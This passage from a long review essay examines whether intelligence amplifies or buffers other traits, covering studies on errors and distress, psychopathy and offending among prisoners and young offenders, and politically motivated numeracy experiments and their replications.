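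After getting these results, the researchers looked at whether mistakes upset some students more than others. Among students one SD above average in ability, those who made more errors during the frustrating round had larger increases in negative feelings. There was no clear relationship among students of average or low ability. The interaction between errors and ability explained 1.4 per cent of the variation in how feelings changed. Abler students also made fewer errors, so the researchers repeated the analysis using how far each student's error count was above or below the number predicted by their ability, and the result was about the same.

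More able students were not more fragile overall, because they were less upset than other students when they made few mistakes. This advantage shrank as mistakes increased, until both groups were about equally upset. Shih and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that more able students expected to do well, so failure surprised them more. These students might also have monitored their errors more closely or cared more about the task, but the study measured none of these.

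This finding could easily be due to chance. Its *p*-value was 0.022, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 2 per cent of the time if there were no real interaction. But the researchers ran this test after their main predictions had failed, alongside 28 tests of whether ability interacted with various personality traits. To allow for so many tests, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 28, which gives 0.0018, and the finding's *p*-value was well above that. Five of the 28 personality tests had *p*-values below 0.05, more than the one or two expected by chance, but none met the stricter threshold.

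Even if the finding is real, it concerns making errors, which is an experience and not a trait. It would suggest that failure can hurt able people more, but not that neuroticism harms them more. None of the interactions between ability and personality traits came close to significance when the outcome was how upset students became.

### What separates amplification from buffering

One explanation for the conflicting results is that some tasks require both ability and a good trait, while others require only one of them. Let $a$ be the chance that a person's ability is enough to get something right, and $t$ the chance that their diligence is. If these chances are independent, then

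$$\text{both needed: } a\,t \qquad\qquad \text{either is enough: } 1-(1-a)(1-t) = a + t - a\,t$$

The product has a plus sign in the first expression, so diligence makes more difference for able people. To learn the wine regions of France, for example, someone has to put in the hours and also remember what he reads. In the second expression the sign is minus, so diligence makes less difference for able people. A builder, for example, will wear a safety harness if he is in the habit of following rules or if he can picture the fall.

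This would explain the safety and wine studies, and might also explain why ability and motivation look additive in most jobs. A nurse needs both to learn about new drugs, but either might be enough to avoid giving the wrong one. The two patterns could largely cancel out when a supervisor gives a single rating for the whole job. Training fits this explanation less well. It is mostly learning, so it should show clear amplification, but the effect of ability rose only from 0.22 at low motivation to 0.26 at high. Van Iddekinge and colleagues suggest that most trainees are highly motivated, which would leave little variation in motivation for ability to multiply.

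The kind of trait probably matters as well. Intelligence plausibly amplifies the benefits of effort, because people who work harder make more use of their ability. Orderliness, by contrast, can replace understanding when someone follows a checklist. Harris-Watson and colleagues measured effort and orderliness together as conscientiousness, and their questions were not balanced enough to separate the two. Anxiety and carelessness mostly interfere with what people are trying to do, so intelligence should help people limit the damage, in line with the philosophical argument about failures of execution.

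The results for weaknesses fit this expectation better than they fit Silver's claim. Neuroticism did less harm to the ratings of able people in the military studies, and low conscientiousness did less harm to their safety at work. None of the studies described here clearly showed that a weakness did more damage to an able person's performance. But these studies are few, and they mostly covered people doing ordinary work under supervision. Their results may not apply to a bad-tempered engineer who owns the company, because he has no boss to overrule him.

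If able people already score near the top of a measure, their other traits could seem to matter less than they do. In the safety study, able employees worked safely whether or not they were conscientious. If most of them already had close to the highest possible rating, supervisors could not have rated the conscientious ones much higher. On the wine test, the average participant answered only about a third of the questions correctly, which left plenty of room for higher scores. However, ceilings are unlikely to explain everything. In the meta-analysis by Van Iddekinge and colleagues, studies that used ratings showed slight amplification, with the effect of ability rising from 0.12 at low motivation to 0.16 at high motivation. Studies that used objective measures, such as sales or scores on simulated tasks, showed almost no change.

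Shih and colleagues propose that buffering becomes stronger the longer a stressful situation lasts. A disorganised person may do as well as anyone on an eight-minute task but fall behind over eight months, so a short experiment gives intelligence little to compensate for. Kulikowski and Ganzach make a related distinction between peak performance, which may depend more on intelligence, and typical, sustained performance, which may depend more on traits like persistence.

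The proposal fits the contrast between the brief tracing task and the safety ratings, but Shih and colleagues made it after seeing their results. The two studies also differed in their participants, stakes and measures. The wine study is hard to reconcile with any simple rule about time, because people can learn about wine over many years and intelligence still amplified the effect of experience. More time gives an able person more opportunities to build on a strength as well as to work around a weakness. An experiment that varied only the length of the task could separate these effects if it measured a good trait and a bad one in the same people.

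## Psychopathic and antisocial traits in intelligent people

In the workplace studies, intelligence mostly limited the damage from weaknesses such as anxiety. If the philosophical argument is right, intelligence should amplify callousness and cruelty. Researchers have tested this mainly on prisoners and young offenders, by checking whether psychopathic traits are linked to more crime among those who score higher on intelligence tests.

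### Intelligence and crime

Intelligent people break the law less often than others. In *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019) cite studies that link lower intelligence scores to delinquency, longer criminal careers and more violence in prison. Joseph Schwartz and colleagues (2015) found that offending fell fairly steadily as test scores rose in a whole birth cohort of Finnish men.

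Police records could exaggerate the link between low IQ and delinquency if less intelligent offenders are easier to catch. In 1988 Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested that explanation on adolescents in Dunedin, New Zealand. They compared delinquents known to the police with others who admitted delinquency but were unknown to them. The two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than adolescents who reported no delinquency. Easier detection can't be the whole explanation, at least for teenage offences.

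The traits behind much serious crime are only weakly related to intelligence. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy, close to Michels's figure. The correlation was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based mainly on a history of lawbreaking, deceit and recklessness, and −0.11 for conduct disorder, its counterpart in children and teenagers. A correlation of −0.13 would put people with an IQ of 130 at about the 40th percentile for antisocial behavior, on average. That estimate is less certain than the others because it comes from only 2,151 people, according to an earlier draft, *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018).

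More intelligent people tended to score slightly higher on the interpersonal part of psychopathy, which covers charm, grandiosity, lying and manipulation (a correlation of 0.14), but slightly lower on the affective part, which covers callousness and lack of remorse (−0.16).

### Cleckley's clever psychopath

The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley created the modern picture of the psychopath in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), which drew on patients he had observed. He listed 16 characteristics, including superficial charm, insincerity, lack of remorse and "good intelligence". *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes him as calling the psychopath "usually more clever than the average person".

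Novels and films turned the intelligent psychopath into a criminal mastermind, such as Hannibal Lecter in *The Silence of the Lambs*. Cleckley did not describe psychopaths as especially violent, and his list of traits also includes poor judgment and a failure to learn from experience. His patients were closer to Silver's brilliant fool, because they could reason well but kept wrecking their own lives for little gain.

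Later data do not support the idea that psychopaths are unusually intelligent. DeLisi, Vaughn and colleagues (2010) found in *The Hannibal Lecter Myth* that psychopathic traits were associated with lower verbal intelligence, and the overall correlation in the meta-analyses is close to zero. Cleckley judged intelligence partly by listening to his patients talk, so he may have mistaken their fluency for ability. Intelligence could still make a psychopath more dangerous, even if psychopaths are not unusually intelligent as a group.

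### Studies that found amplification

Peter Johansson and Margaret Kerr (2005) tested this idea on adult prisoners. The psychopathic prisoners were no more intelligent than the rest, but those with higher intelligence scores, especially on verbal tests, had started offending earlier and had more serious records than other psychopathic prisoners. Among prisoners who were not psychopathic, those with higher scores had caused the least trouble. Intelligence seems to have restrained ordinary offenders but made psychopathic ones worse, and because these effects run in opposite directions, a change of scale can't remove the difference between the groups.

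Benjamin Lahey and colleagues reported a similar crossover in 1995, after following children with conduct problems for four years. More intelligent children tended to grow out of their problems, unless a parent had a history of antisocial personality disorder. In that case their problems lasted longer than those of less intelligent children.

Muñoz, Frick and colleagues (2008), in *Verbal Ability and Delinquency*, studied 100 boys aged 13 to 18 in an American detention centre. The boys took a vocabulary test, filled in a questionnaire on callousness and answered eight questions about violent offences. The researchers split the group at the midpoint on vocabulary and again on callousness. The average violence scores were:

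| | Lower vocabulary | Higher vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Less callous | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| More callous | 2.05 | 2.88 |

Among boys with stronger vocabularies, the callous ones reported about 50 per cent more violence than the others, but among boys with weaker vocabularies, they reported slightly less.

The interaction accounted for 4 per cent of the differences in violence, but this result depended on splitting the boys' scores into halves. When the researchers used the exact scores instead, the interaction explained no more than 2 per cent and was not significant. Exact scores hold more information, so they should usually show a real effect more clearly. The researchers also found no interaction for the boys' age at their first offence, the only outcome taken from official records.

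Muñoz and colleagues also had the boys play a rigged computer game against an imaginary opponent who taunted them. The callous boys with better vocabularies reacted least to the strongest taunts, as measured by sweat on their fingers. The researchers suggest that this emotional flatness, rather than verbal ability, might account for the violence. If so, the brighter callous boys may have been more callous than their questionnaires showed, and their intelligence may not have contributed to the violence.

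The largest test of the interaction between psychopathy and IQ is by Ashley Hampton, Deborah Drabick and Laurence Steinberg (2014), who used data on 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Trained interviewers rated their psychopathic traits, and the offenders took a short IQ test and reported their crimes at the start and three and seven years later. Palo Alto University's summary of the results, *IQ Moderates the Relation between Psychopathy and Juvenile Offending*, reports that at the start, psychopathy was more strongly related to both aggressive crime and crime for money among those with higher IQs, and the worst offenders were high in both psychopathy and IQ.

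The later results were inconsistent. After three years, the interaction appeared for crimes committed for money but not for aggression. After seven years, the pattern was reversed, and the interaction appeared with only one of the three psychopathy scores. If intelligence consistently made psychopathic young people more dangerous, the interaction should have appeared for the same kinds of crime each time.

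Myers (2016), in *Examination of the Successful Psychopathy Conceptualization in Youth with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, followed 1,216 boys for two years after their first offence. Higher intelligence strengthened the link between callousness and physical aggression, but did not change the link between callousness and the number of kinds of crime the boys admitted. Each extra point on the callousness questionnaire went with about 4 per cent more aggression in a boy of average IQ for the sample, and roughly 5 to 6 per cent more in a boy whose IQ was 15 points higher. Because these are percentage increases, a higher starting level of aggression among brighter boys would not by itself explain the difference.

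Myers ran 21 tests of whether intelligence, impulse control or a measure of self-restraint changed the effects of callousness on crime and aggression. Only two were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Neither was significant when she did not adjust for time spent in custody.

González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, studied 269 men aged 18 to 25 in Swedish prisons. They tested four parts of psychopathy separately and found amplification only for the interpersonal part, which covers charm and deceit. Higher scores on this part were associated with more lifetime aggression among men of average intelligence but less among men with IQs below 90. However, most of the men scored zero on it, so the result depends on a minority, and the full statistical model explained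 only about 3 per cent of the differences in aggression.

### Studies that found additive effects or buffering

Other researchers have found the most violence among psychopathic offenders with low IQs. Fegadel and Jennings (2016), in *Intelligence (IQ) and Crime*, describe a study by Zach Walsh, Marc Swogger and David Kosson (2004) of 326 white and 348 black men in prison. Psychopathy correlated with violence at 0.20 in both groups. IQ correlated with violence at −0.13 among the white men, but not significantly among the black men. Walsh and colleagues concluded that the effects of psychopathy and low IQ simply added up.

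The white men's figures show how this can happen. Assuming IQ and psychopathy are unrelated, a man one SD above average in psychopathy should be about 0.33 SDs more violent than average if his IQ is one SD below average, but only 0.07 SDs more violent if his IQ is one SD above average. Yet one more SD of psychopathy adds the same amount of violence at either IQ.

*Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Recidivism in Child Molesters* (Beggs and Grace, 2008) provides better evidence of buffering. Beggs and Grace followed 216 men who had completed a 32-week treatment programme in a New Zealand prison. Intelligence by itself did not predict who would reoffend, but it interacted with psychopathy in predicting sexual, violent and general reoffending. Men with relatively low intelligence and high psychopathy were more than four times as likely as the other men to be convicted of another sexual offence.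 Intelligence did not interact in the same way with a standard risk score, so the effect seems specific to psychopathy. But new sexual convictions are usually rare within a few years, so the fourfold difference could depend on a small number of cases.

Wall, Sellbom and Goodwin (2013), in *Examination of Intelligence as a Compensatory Factor in Non-Criminal Psychopathy*, tested whether intelligence weakens the link between psychopathic traits and crime in people outside prison. They gave 372 American students, three quarters of them women, a psychopathy questionnaire and a short intelligence test, and asked which of 16 crimes they had committed. Half admitted at least one, most often drink-driving. Psychopathic traits had a weaker link with crime among the more intelligent students, particularly those with better vocabularies. But self-centred impulsivity had a stronger link with crime among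 students who were better at abstract puzzles.

| Study | People | Outcome | How intelligence changed the effect of psychopathic traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and Kerr | Adult prisoners | Start and severity of offending | Amplified |
| Muñoz and colleagues | 100 detained boys | Self-reported violence | Amplified in one of two analyses |
| Hampton and colleagues | 1,354 young offenders | Self-reported crime | Amplified at first, inconsistently later |
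| Myers | 1,216 first-time offenders | Self-reported crime and aggression | Slightly amplified for aggression only |
| González Moraga and colleagues | 269 violent offenders | Aggression, from interviews and files | Amplified for one part of psychopathy in four |
| Walsh and colleagues | 674 prisoners | Violence | No change (additive) |
| Beggs and Grace | 216 treated sex offenders | New convictions | Buffered |
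| Wall and colleagues | 372 students | Self-reported crime | Mostly buffered |

More of these studies found amplification than buffering, so the research on psychopathic traits is the best evidence so far for the part of Silver's claim about bad traits. But the effects are small, and several disappeared when the researchers changed the analysis or waited a few years.

The results also don't match the prediction that intelligence would amplify callousness and buffer impulsiveness. Muñoz and colleagues found some amplification for callousness and none for impulsiveness, as expected, but González Moraga and colleagues found no interaction for either trait, and Wall and colleagues found none for coldheartedness.

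One possible reason for the conflict is that students have more to lose than detained boys. A selfish student who thinks ahead can see that a conviction would ruin her career. A boy already in detention may see fewer reasons to hold back, so his intelligence may do more to help him get what he wants than to restrain him.

The samples also provide little evidence about high intelligence. The boys in the study by Muñoz and colleagues had an average vocabulary score of 82 on a scale like that of IQ. If their scores followed a bell curve, the "higher" half averaged about 95, still below the national average. Intelligence could make callous people more dangerous at scores between 80 and 100 but have quite different effects at 130.

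### Crimes that go undetected

Conviction records can make intelligence seem to weaken the effect of callousness on crime when it only helps people avoid getting caught. Suppose callousness raises the number of crimes a man commits from five a year to ten, whatever his intelligence. If the courts convict a less intelligent man for one crime in five and a more intelligent man for one in 20, the five extra crimes add one conviction a year for the less intelligent man and one every four years for the more intelligent man.

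This might explain the result for reconvictions in New Zealand, but it can't explain why more intelligent psychopathic students admitted fewer crimes on an anonymous-style checklist, unless they were also more guarded in their answers. Official records don't always suggest buffering either. In Myers's data, the interaction for arrests leaned towards amplification but fell just short of significance.

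In 1977 the psychologist Cathy Widom looked for psychopaths outside prison by advertising for people with traits such as egocentrism, fearlessness and a taste for adventure. Wall and colleagues report that her volunteers resembled imprisoned psychopaths in many ways, including how often the police had arrested them, but had fewer convictions. They were also more intelligent, which fits the idea that clever psychopaths escape punishment. But the volunteers were better off too, and money for a good lawyer could have the same effect.

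Myers cites research in which serial killers with strong psychopathic traits planned carefully, using restraints, moving their victims and leaving bodies in remote places. But such planning doesn't show that they had high IQs. Researchers also can't compare these killers with any the police never identified.

### Oleson's survey of people with very high IQs

For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson surveyed more than 400 adults with an average IQ of nearly 150 to learn about crimes that never reach the police. Many belonged to a society for people with very high scores. He asked them about 72 offences, from minor misconduct to serious violence, and interviewed 44 of them. The high-IQ group reported somewhat more offending than a comparison group with lower scores.

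This seems to contradict the finding that crime falls as intelligence rises, but Oleson's respondents may be unlike other people with high IQs. Most people with high IQs never join a high-IQ society, and those who do may be more frustrated with ordinary life or keener to stand out. Members with interesting crimes to report may also have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire about crime. Lifetime totals depend on age too, because older people have had more years to break the law.

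A representative sample would be hard to assemble because only about one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or more. A random survey would need nearly a million people to find 400 of them. Oleson's survey does show that very intelligent people commit many kinds of crime, including some that never reach a court. But to test for amplification, Oleson would have had to check whether callousness, for example, was associated with a larger increase in crime in the high-IQ group than in the comparison group.

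### How serious the harm is

The harm that intelligent offenders do may be less impulsive and more planned. PsyPost's *People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* reports a meta-analysis by psychobiologist Ángel Romero-Martínez and colleagues that linked lower intelligence to impulsive violence. Wall and colleagues cite a 2010 study of adolescents with severe conduct problems that found those with higher verbal IQs were less prone to impulsive physical aggression but more prone to premeditated theft. This matches the philosophical argument that intelligence should matter most for harm that takes planning.

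At work, planned harm often stays within the law or out of sight. Myers cites studies suggesting that professionals with psychopathic traits embezzle money, cheat on their taxes, and hurt colleagues by excluding them or spreading lies. With more intelligence and a better job, a callous person who might have hit a rival could ruin the rival's reputation instead. These accounts make it plausible that intelligence amplifies bad traits, but they don't test the idea. To test it, a researcher would need to compare the damage done by callous and less callous managers of both high and low ability.

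The prison studies can't fill this gap, because they mostly count offences or kinds of offence. On the crime questionnaire Myers used, for example, a boy's score was the number of different crimes he admitted, out of 24 that ranged from damaging property to homicide. By this method, someone who had broken a window, stolen a bicycle and sold drugs would score higher than someone whose only crime was murder, or a finance director whose only crime was emptying a pension fund.

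## Political belief and motivated reasoning: does ability entrench what people already think?

Clever people who go wrong are more likely to hold a mistaken belief and defend it well than to commit a crime. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as the tendency to arrive at the conclusions one wants to arrive at. If people often reason this way, higher intelligence might help them find more arguments for their own side and more flaws in the evidence against it. Intelligence would then amplify the way loyalty to a side distorts judgment.

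Higher ability could just as plausibly weaken the influence of party on what people conclude. If people misread political evidence because they are bad with numbers or trust their first impression, more able people would make fewer mistakes.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, favours the first prediction. He and his colleagues argue that people protect their standing among those who share their values. One voter's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but the voter can lose the trust of friends and colleagues, or even a job, if they find that opinion disloyal. It may therefore be in each person's interest to believe what their group believes, although the country makes worse decisions when everyone does so. Under this theory, intelligence still helps people achieve their goals, but the goal is acceptance by the group rather than truth. That could explain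 why Talmadge, the segregationist governor, kept his racial beliefs despite his good mind, since his voters would probably have disapproved if he had changed them.

### Climate change and scientific knowledge

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) found in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* that the Americans with the most scientific knowledge and the best technical reasoning were the most divided over climate change, though not the most worried about it. If ignorance caused the disagreement, people who know more science should agree with one another more.

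A survey like this can't show that people used their knowledge to defend their side. People who read about science may also follow politics more closely, and so know more about what their party's leaders think. They may also get their information from different experts.

Climate change may also be an unusual topic. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans (691 and 1,018 people) about 17 scientific topics that other people had judged politically divisive. Their score for "cognitive sophistication" combined performance on puzzles with tempting wrong answers, willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes, and resistance to finding deep meaning in randomly generated sentences. The table shows how this score correlated with holding the scientific view on five of the topics.

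| Topic | First sample: Democrats / Republicans | Second sample: Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 / −0.04 | 0.40 / −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 / 0.01 | 0.27 / −0.15 |
| Big Bang | 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.21 / −0.21 |
| Vaccines | 0.37 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.33 |

Pennycook and colleagues reasoned that if ability helps people defend their side, it should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. That happened on three topics in the second sample and on none in the first. More sophisticated people were more likely to hold the scientific view in 40 of the 68 correlations, counting each party in each sample separately, and less likely in only six.

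However, sophistication can amplify partisanship without moving the parties in opposite directions, as long as party matters more among sophisticated people. By that standard, the survey gives Kahan more support. On 12 of the 17 topics, the effect of sophistication differed between the parties. Often, more sophisticated people were more likely to hold the scientific view if their party found it congenial, while sophistication made little difference in the other party. Sophisticated Democrats and Republicans were further apart on global warming than less sophisticated ones in both samples, so the 2012 finding about climate change seems to be real, though its cause remains uncertain.

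### The skin-cream and gun-control experiment

To find out whether people bend their reasoning to suit their politics, researchers can give everyone the same evidence and change only what it is about. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, did this with 1,111 American adults. They first measured each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, using nine word problems. Then they asked what a set of invented results showed. One version described a trial of a cream for skin rashes, with figures that Yu and Opfer (2024) reproduce in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*:

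| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

The cream seems to have made things worse. Of the 298 patients who used it, 75 per cent got better, compared with 84 per cent of the 128 who did not use it. Many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is far more than 75 in the top row, and others because 223 is more than 107 in the first column. Neither comparison shows that it works, because patients can recover without treatment and the two groups differ in size.

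Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from a study of cities. The top row showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, the bottom row showed cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime fell or rose. With the numbers arranged as above, the correct conclusion was that the ban made crime more likely to rise, which suits most conservatives. For some participants the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the correct conclusion was that the ban made crime more likely to fall, which suits most liberals. They also swapped the headings in the skin-cream trial, which made four versions in all, and each person saw only one.

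Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, more numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun-control versions, numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The next table shows how much more likely someone who scored seven on the numeracy test was to read the results correctly than someone who scored three, according to the researchers' statistical model.

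| | Correct answer welcome | Correct answer unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 percentage points | 11 percentage points |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 percentage points | 3 percentage points |

As a result, the most numerate people were the most divided. People who would welcome the correct answer were more likely to find it than those who would not, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

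Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that people who see the answer they want in a quick look at the table accept it, however good they are with numbers. People who see an answer they dislike look again, and the more numerate among them are more likely to discover that their first impression was wrong.

The two gaps differed by 20 points, plus or minus 16, so numeracy might have widened the gap by as little as 4 points or as much as 36.

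The study also did not find that numerate people were worse at reading unwelcome evidence. The gains of 11 and 3 points in the right-hand column were too small to distinguish from zero. Highly numerate partisans disagreed more because they were right more often when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy therefore amplified disagreement without making numerate people less accurate, which doesn't explain why a brilliant partisan might hold sillier views than a less intelligent one with the same politics.

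### Attempts to repeat the experiment

*Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) was an early failure to repeat the result. Participants did reason in a way that favoured their politics, but the more numerate ones did not do so more than the others. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) tested 3,000 people and, according to Yu and Opfer, found no general interaction between numeracy and political ideology.

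Kahan and Peters responded to the early failures by arguing that small samples of easily recruited volunteers do not represent ordinary partisans. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, used a panel recruited by random sampling from the American population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw the original numbers presented as a study of gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

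Politics again affected how people read the table. They were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the correct answer suited their side. But numeracy helped almost exactly as much when the correct answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome (estimates of 0.110 and 0.111), so its effect added to that of partisanship without changing it.

The results for gun control, the original topic, even leaned towards buffering. When the correct answer fit participants' politics, accuracy rose by 19 points among the less numerate half but by only 2 points among the more numerate half. The results for taxation leaned towards amplification. Neither interaction was statistically significant, and some scatter in both directions is expected across five topics.

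Stagnaro and colleagues also list ten earlier attempts by other teams to reproduce the original finding. One, in Australia, succeeded, six failed, and three had mixed results, including the study by Persson and colleagues. One of the six, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, tested 1,114 people on questions about topics such as masks and vaccines. Democrats and Republicans read the figures almost equally well whichever conclusion the figures supported, so in that study there was no political bias for numeracy to amplify.

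The original study may have been right about Americans in 2013, when Kahan and colleagues collected their data. A simpler explanation is that it overestimated a small or non-existent effect. Gelman showed that this often happens when a study barely detects an interaction.

### How prior beliefs can look like political bias

Even a successful replication would leave a second problem. Democrats and Republicans differ in their existing beliefs as well as in which side they want to win. *Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, illustrates this with another experiment by Kahan, who asked people to judge whether a set of reasoning puzzles was a good test of open-mindedness. He told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that climate sceptics do. Participants rated the test more highly when told that their own side did better on it, and this difference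 was largest among those who had scored highest on the puzzles.

Someone who already thinks that climate sceptics are stubborn has a reason to doubt a test that rates them as open-minded, even if that doubt looks like bias. Nobody would call it motivated reasoning to doubt a bathroom scale that showed a child weighing more than an adult.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose all readers think there is a 70 per cent chance that a new study of a gun ban is sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and an unsound one gets it half the time. If $p$ is the probability that a reader gave beforehand to the ban reducing crime, and the study concludes that it does, the reader should now judge the study to be sound with probability

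$$\frac{0.7\,p}{0.7\,p + 0.3 \times 0.5}$$

A reader who was 80 per cent sure that bans reduce crime should now be 79 per cent confident in the study, while a reader who was 20 per cent sure should be 48 per cent confident, a difference of 31 points. If better-informed people hold firmer opinions, say 95 and 5 per cent, the difference grows to 63 points. The best-informed people would then be the most polarised in judging the same evidence, although none of them had reasoned dishonestly.

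The gun-control task is slightly different because participants judge what the figures show, not whether to believe them, but their prior beliefs could still affect their answers. An accountant is more likely to recheck a surprising total than an expected one. That is a sensible use of time, but it means that people catch more of the errors that lead to unexpected results. If able people are better at finding an error once they look for it, expectations will affect their answers more.

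Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, tried to separate the influence of political identity from that of prior beliefs by measuring what people in three studies already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but no more among sophisticated people than among others. Prior beliefs also affected reasoning, and their effect tended to be larger among sophisticated people.

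Yu and Opfer obtained a similar result with 1,000 Americans recruited online. Numeracy did not significantly strengthen the effect of political outlook. But numerate people's answers depended more on whether the data agreed with their prior opinion of gun control or the skin cream. This happened even for the skin cream, which is not a partisan issue.

Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis. Oddly, more numerate people in their data did worse than less numerate people when the correct answer was that crime or the rash decreased, which did not happen in the original study. The result therefore supports the amplification of prior beliefs less strongly than the three studies by Tappin and colleagues do.

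People can also criticise evidence and still learn from it. In a 1987 study that Tappin and colleagues describe, the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people a report linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than others did, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. If intelligent partisans respond the same way, studies that ask them to rate evidence will overstate how stubborn they are.

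For this reason, *Bayesian or biased?* measured how far people changed their minds. In the first of two studies, 501 Americans judged how likely 16 political statements were to be true, such as a claim that wages rose in President Obama's last four years. After each judgment they saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew would be correct two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again.

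Probability theory specifies how much a person should change their belief. If someone thinks a statement has a 40 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 2 to 3. Being told "true" should double those odds to 4 to 3, or 57 per cent, and being told "false" should halve them to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent. A biased Democrat would change their belief by more than this after good news for the Democrats, or by less after bad news.

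Across the two studies, people who were better at the reasoning puzzles ended up closer to the correct probabilities and showed little sign of making larger errors in their party's favour. This is good evidence that ability does not stop people from learning unwelcome facts. But it is a weak test of the lawyer theory, because a single word gives a skilled arguer very little to dispute.

### Favouring one's own side and not noticing it

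Psychologists use the term "myside bias" for the tendency to seek, judge and produce evidence in ways that favour one's existing opinions. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Sense* gives an example from research on this bias. American volunteers said a dangerous German car should be banned from the road but judged American cars with the same safety record less harshly.

In another task, people list arguments for and against their own position, and most list more arguments for it. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed studies using many such tasks in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. Because the bias is the effect of taking a side, this is evidence against intelligence either amplifying or buffering that effect.

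Much of this evidence comes from university students, whose narrow range of ability could hide a modest relationship. But Stagnaro and colleagues studied a large American sample that did not have this problem, and they reached the same conclusion. The findings on prejudice are similar. More able people were about as biased overall as others, but they disliked different groups.

The result is surprising because intelligent people avoid many other reasoning errors. One possible explanation is that an intelligence test makes it obvious when to think hard, while nothing signals this to someone who already has a satisfying opinion about cars or taxes.

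Intelligence doesn't seem to help people recognize their own biases. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described well-known thinking errors to people and asked how prone they were to each one compared with others. Most thought they were less prone, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. More able people had it too and, if anything, slightly more strongly. People without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

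This gives some reason to doubt Singal's suggestion that people with higher IQs are better at understanding their own limits. A person may know how little chemistry they understand and still be unaware that they judge their own party leniently. The blind spot could also make other biases harder to correct, since people are unlikely to look for errors they are sure they haven't made.

### Whether intelligent people value truth more

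Contrary to Kahan, the political commentator Richard Hanania (2026) argues in *Why Smart People Value Truth More* that smarter people tend to have better political opinions. He thinks this must be true almost by definition, because a high IQ means being better at empirical and moral reasoning. He also argues that people want society to reward whatever they are good at, so athletes value athletic ability and academics value education. Intelligent people are good at weighing evidence and making consistent arguments, so they want status to depend on those skills.

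The first argument assumes that people who can reason well about politics do so. Kahan's theory and the research on myside bias both contradict that assumption, though both are compatible with people having the ability.

The argument about status is more interesting because Kahan also starts from status and reaches the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion holds probably depends largely on the audience. A writer whose readers like to see arguments corrected can gain respect by admitting a mistake, while an equally intelligent writer with a partisan following may gain more by finding a clever defence of whatever their party has just done. Intelligence would help both writers gain status, but it wouldn't determine whether they sought it by admitting mistakes or by defending their party.

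Hanania offers no data for the argument about status, but some existing evidence fits it. In both of Pennycook and colleagues' samples, people who did better on the reasoning puzzles agreed more strongly that beliefs should change with the evidence (correlations of 0.33 and 0.41). But agreeing with this on a questionnaire is easy, and people can sincerely admire open-mindedness without practising it. More sophisticated people are also more accurate about science and political statements, which fits his view but could come from skill alone.

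Evidence that party influences people less as their ability rises would be stronger support for the idea that intelligent people care more about truth, since people who care more about truth should check a welcome answer almost as carefully as an unwelcome one. Stagnaro and colleagues found no such decline overall. Researchers could also pay people for correct answers. If less able people misread political evidence because they don't care enough about truth, payment should improve their answers more than those of able people, who would already be trying. If they misread it because they lack the skill, payment should make little difference.

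### Party loyalty and prior beliefs

The evidence suggests that higher ability does not strengthen partisan bias, and there is no consistent sign that it weakens it. The larger experiments, which control what evidence people see, mostly find that partisanship biases able people about as much as everyone else, although surveys find wider political divisions among able people on topics such as climate change. The experiments measured numeracy or performance on short reasoning puzzles, which are related to general intelligence but are not full IQ tests, and they included few people with very high scores.

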